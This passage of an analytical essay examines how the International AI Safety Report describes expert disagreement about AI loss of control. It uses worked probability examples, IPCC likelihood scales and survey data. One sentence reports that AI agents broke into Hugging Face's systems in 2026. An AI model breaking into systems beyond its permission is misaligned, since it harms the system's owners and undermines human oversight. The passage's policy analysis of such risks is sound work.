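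Few named critics seem to have published a detailed case that the Report's findings are too alarmist or too cautious. The clearest complaint of alarmism is still the one Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, made in 2024. In his essay on AI safety, Bengio answers sceptics in general, not critics of the Report.

The Report has few critics, possibly because it is sound. It is also a long document that recommends nothing, which gives opponents little to attack, and many of the people best qualified to criticise it helped to produce it.

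### How the Report describes disagreement: loss of control

Loss of control is a good test of how the Report handles disagreement, because contributors' views on it differ widely. In the interim report, Bengio called the likelihood of extreme failures "highly contentious". He cited the 2023 statement on extinction, which he had signed, but noted that it does not explicitly mention loss of control and that scientists' opinions cannot replace research.

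The January 2025 edition divides experts into three groups, who find loss of control implausible, modestly likely or likely. The 2026 section has only two groups, those who consider such scenarios implausible and those who think them likely enough to merit attention. The second group would include both a researcher who puts the risk at 2% and one who puts it at 80%, although they would probably want very different policies.

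Neither version gives the number of experts who hold each view. The three-way description would fit a group of 100 experts in which 80 find loss of control implausible, 10 see a modest likelihood and 10 find it likely. It would fit equally well if only 10 found it implausible and 80 found it likely. The difference should matter a great deal to a minister, but the phrase "some experts" covers both cases.

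The Report is much better at explaining why experts disagree. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. In January 2025, Bengio also claimed that AI was unlikely to develop the necessary capabilities within several years unless progress was extremely rapid, in which case nobody could rule this out.

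Experts can accept a conditional claim like this and still reach very different conclusions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two experts agree that the risk is 20% if progress is extremely rapid and 1% if it is not. One gives extremely rapid progress a 5% chance, so her overall estimate is about 2%. The other gives it a 60% chance, so his is about 12%. This sixfold difference comes entirely from their forecasts of progress. Agreement on conditional claims is more useful to a government than the three core findings, because it shows which evidence would bring the experts closer together.

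The January edition also states plainly that experts agree existing systems could not create any meaningful risk of active loss of control. One would not expect such a reassuring claim from a Chair who was exaggerating the danger. That consensus may not have lasted. The 2026 edition repeats the assessment of current systems, but it considers only evidence from before December 2025, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026.

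The IPCC's climate reports tie standard terms to numerical ranges. "Likely", for instance, means a probability of at least 66%. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), a paper proposing a role for one of the main machine learning conferences, recommends this practice, which could make words such as "some" and "likely" less vague. The 2026 edition of the AI Safety Report has a long glossary, but it gives no such numbers.

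A scale of this kind would help with topics on which experts roughly agree, but less with loss of control, because a single term cannot cover estimates from 2% to 80%. The same paper notes that the IPCC's search for consensus has drawn criticism for favouring expected outcomes over extreme ones, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

For those risks, the Report could show how opinion is distributed. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Most of the researchers they contacted did not reply, and opinions may have changed since. The Secretariat could put a similar question to the writers, advisers and nominees before each edition and publish each group's answers separately.
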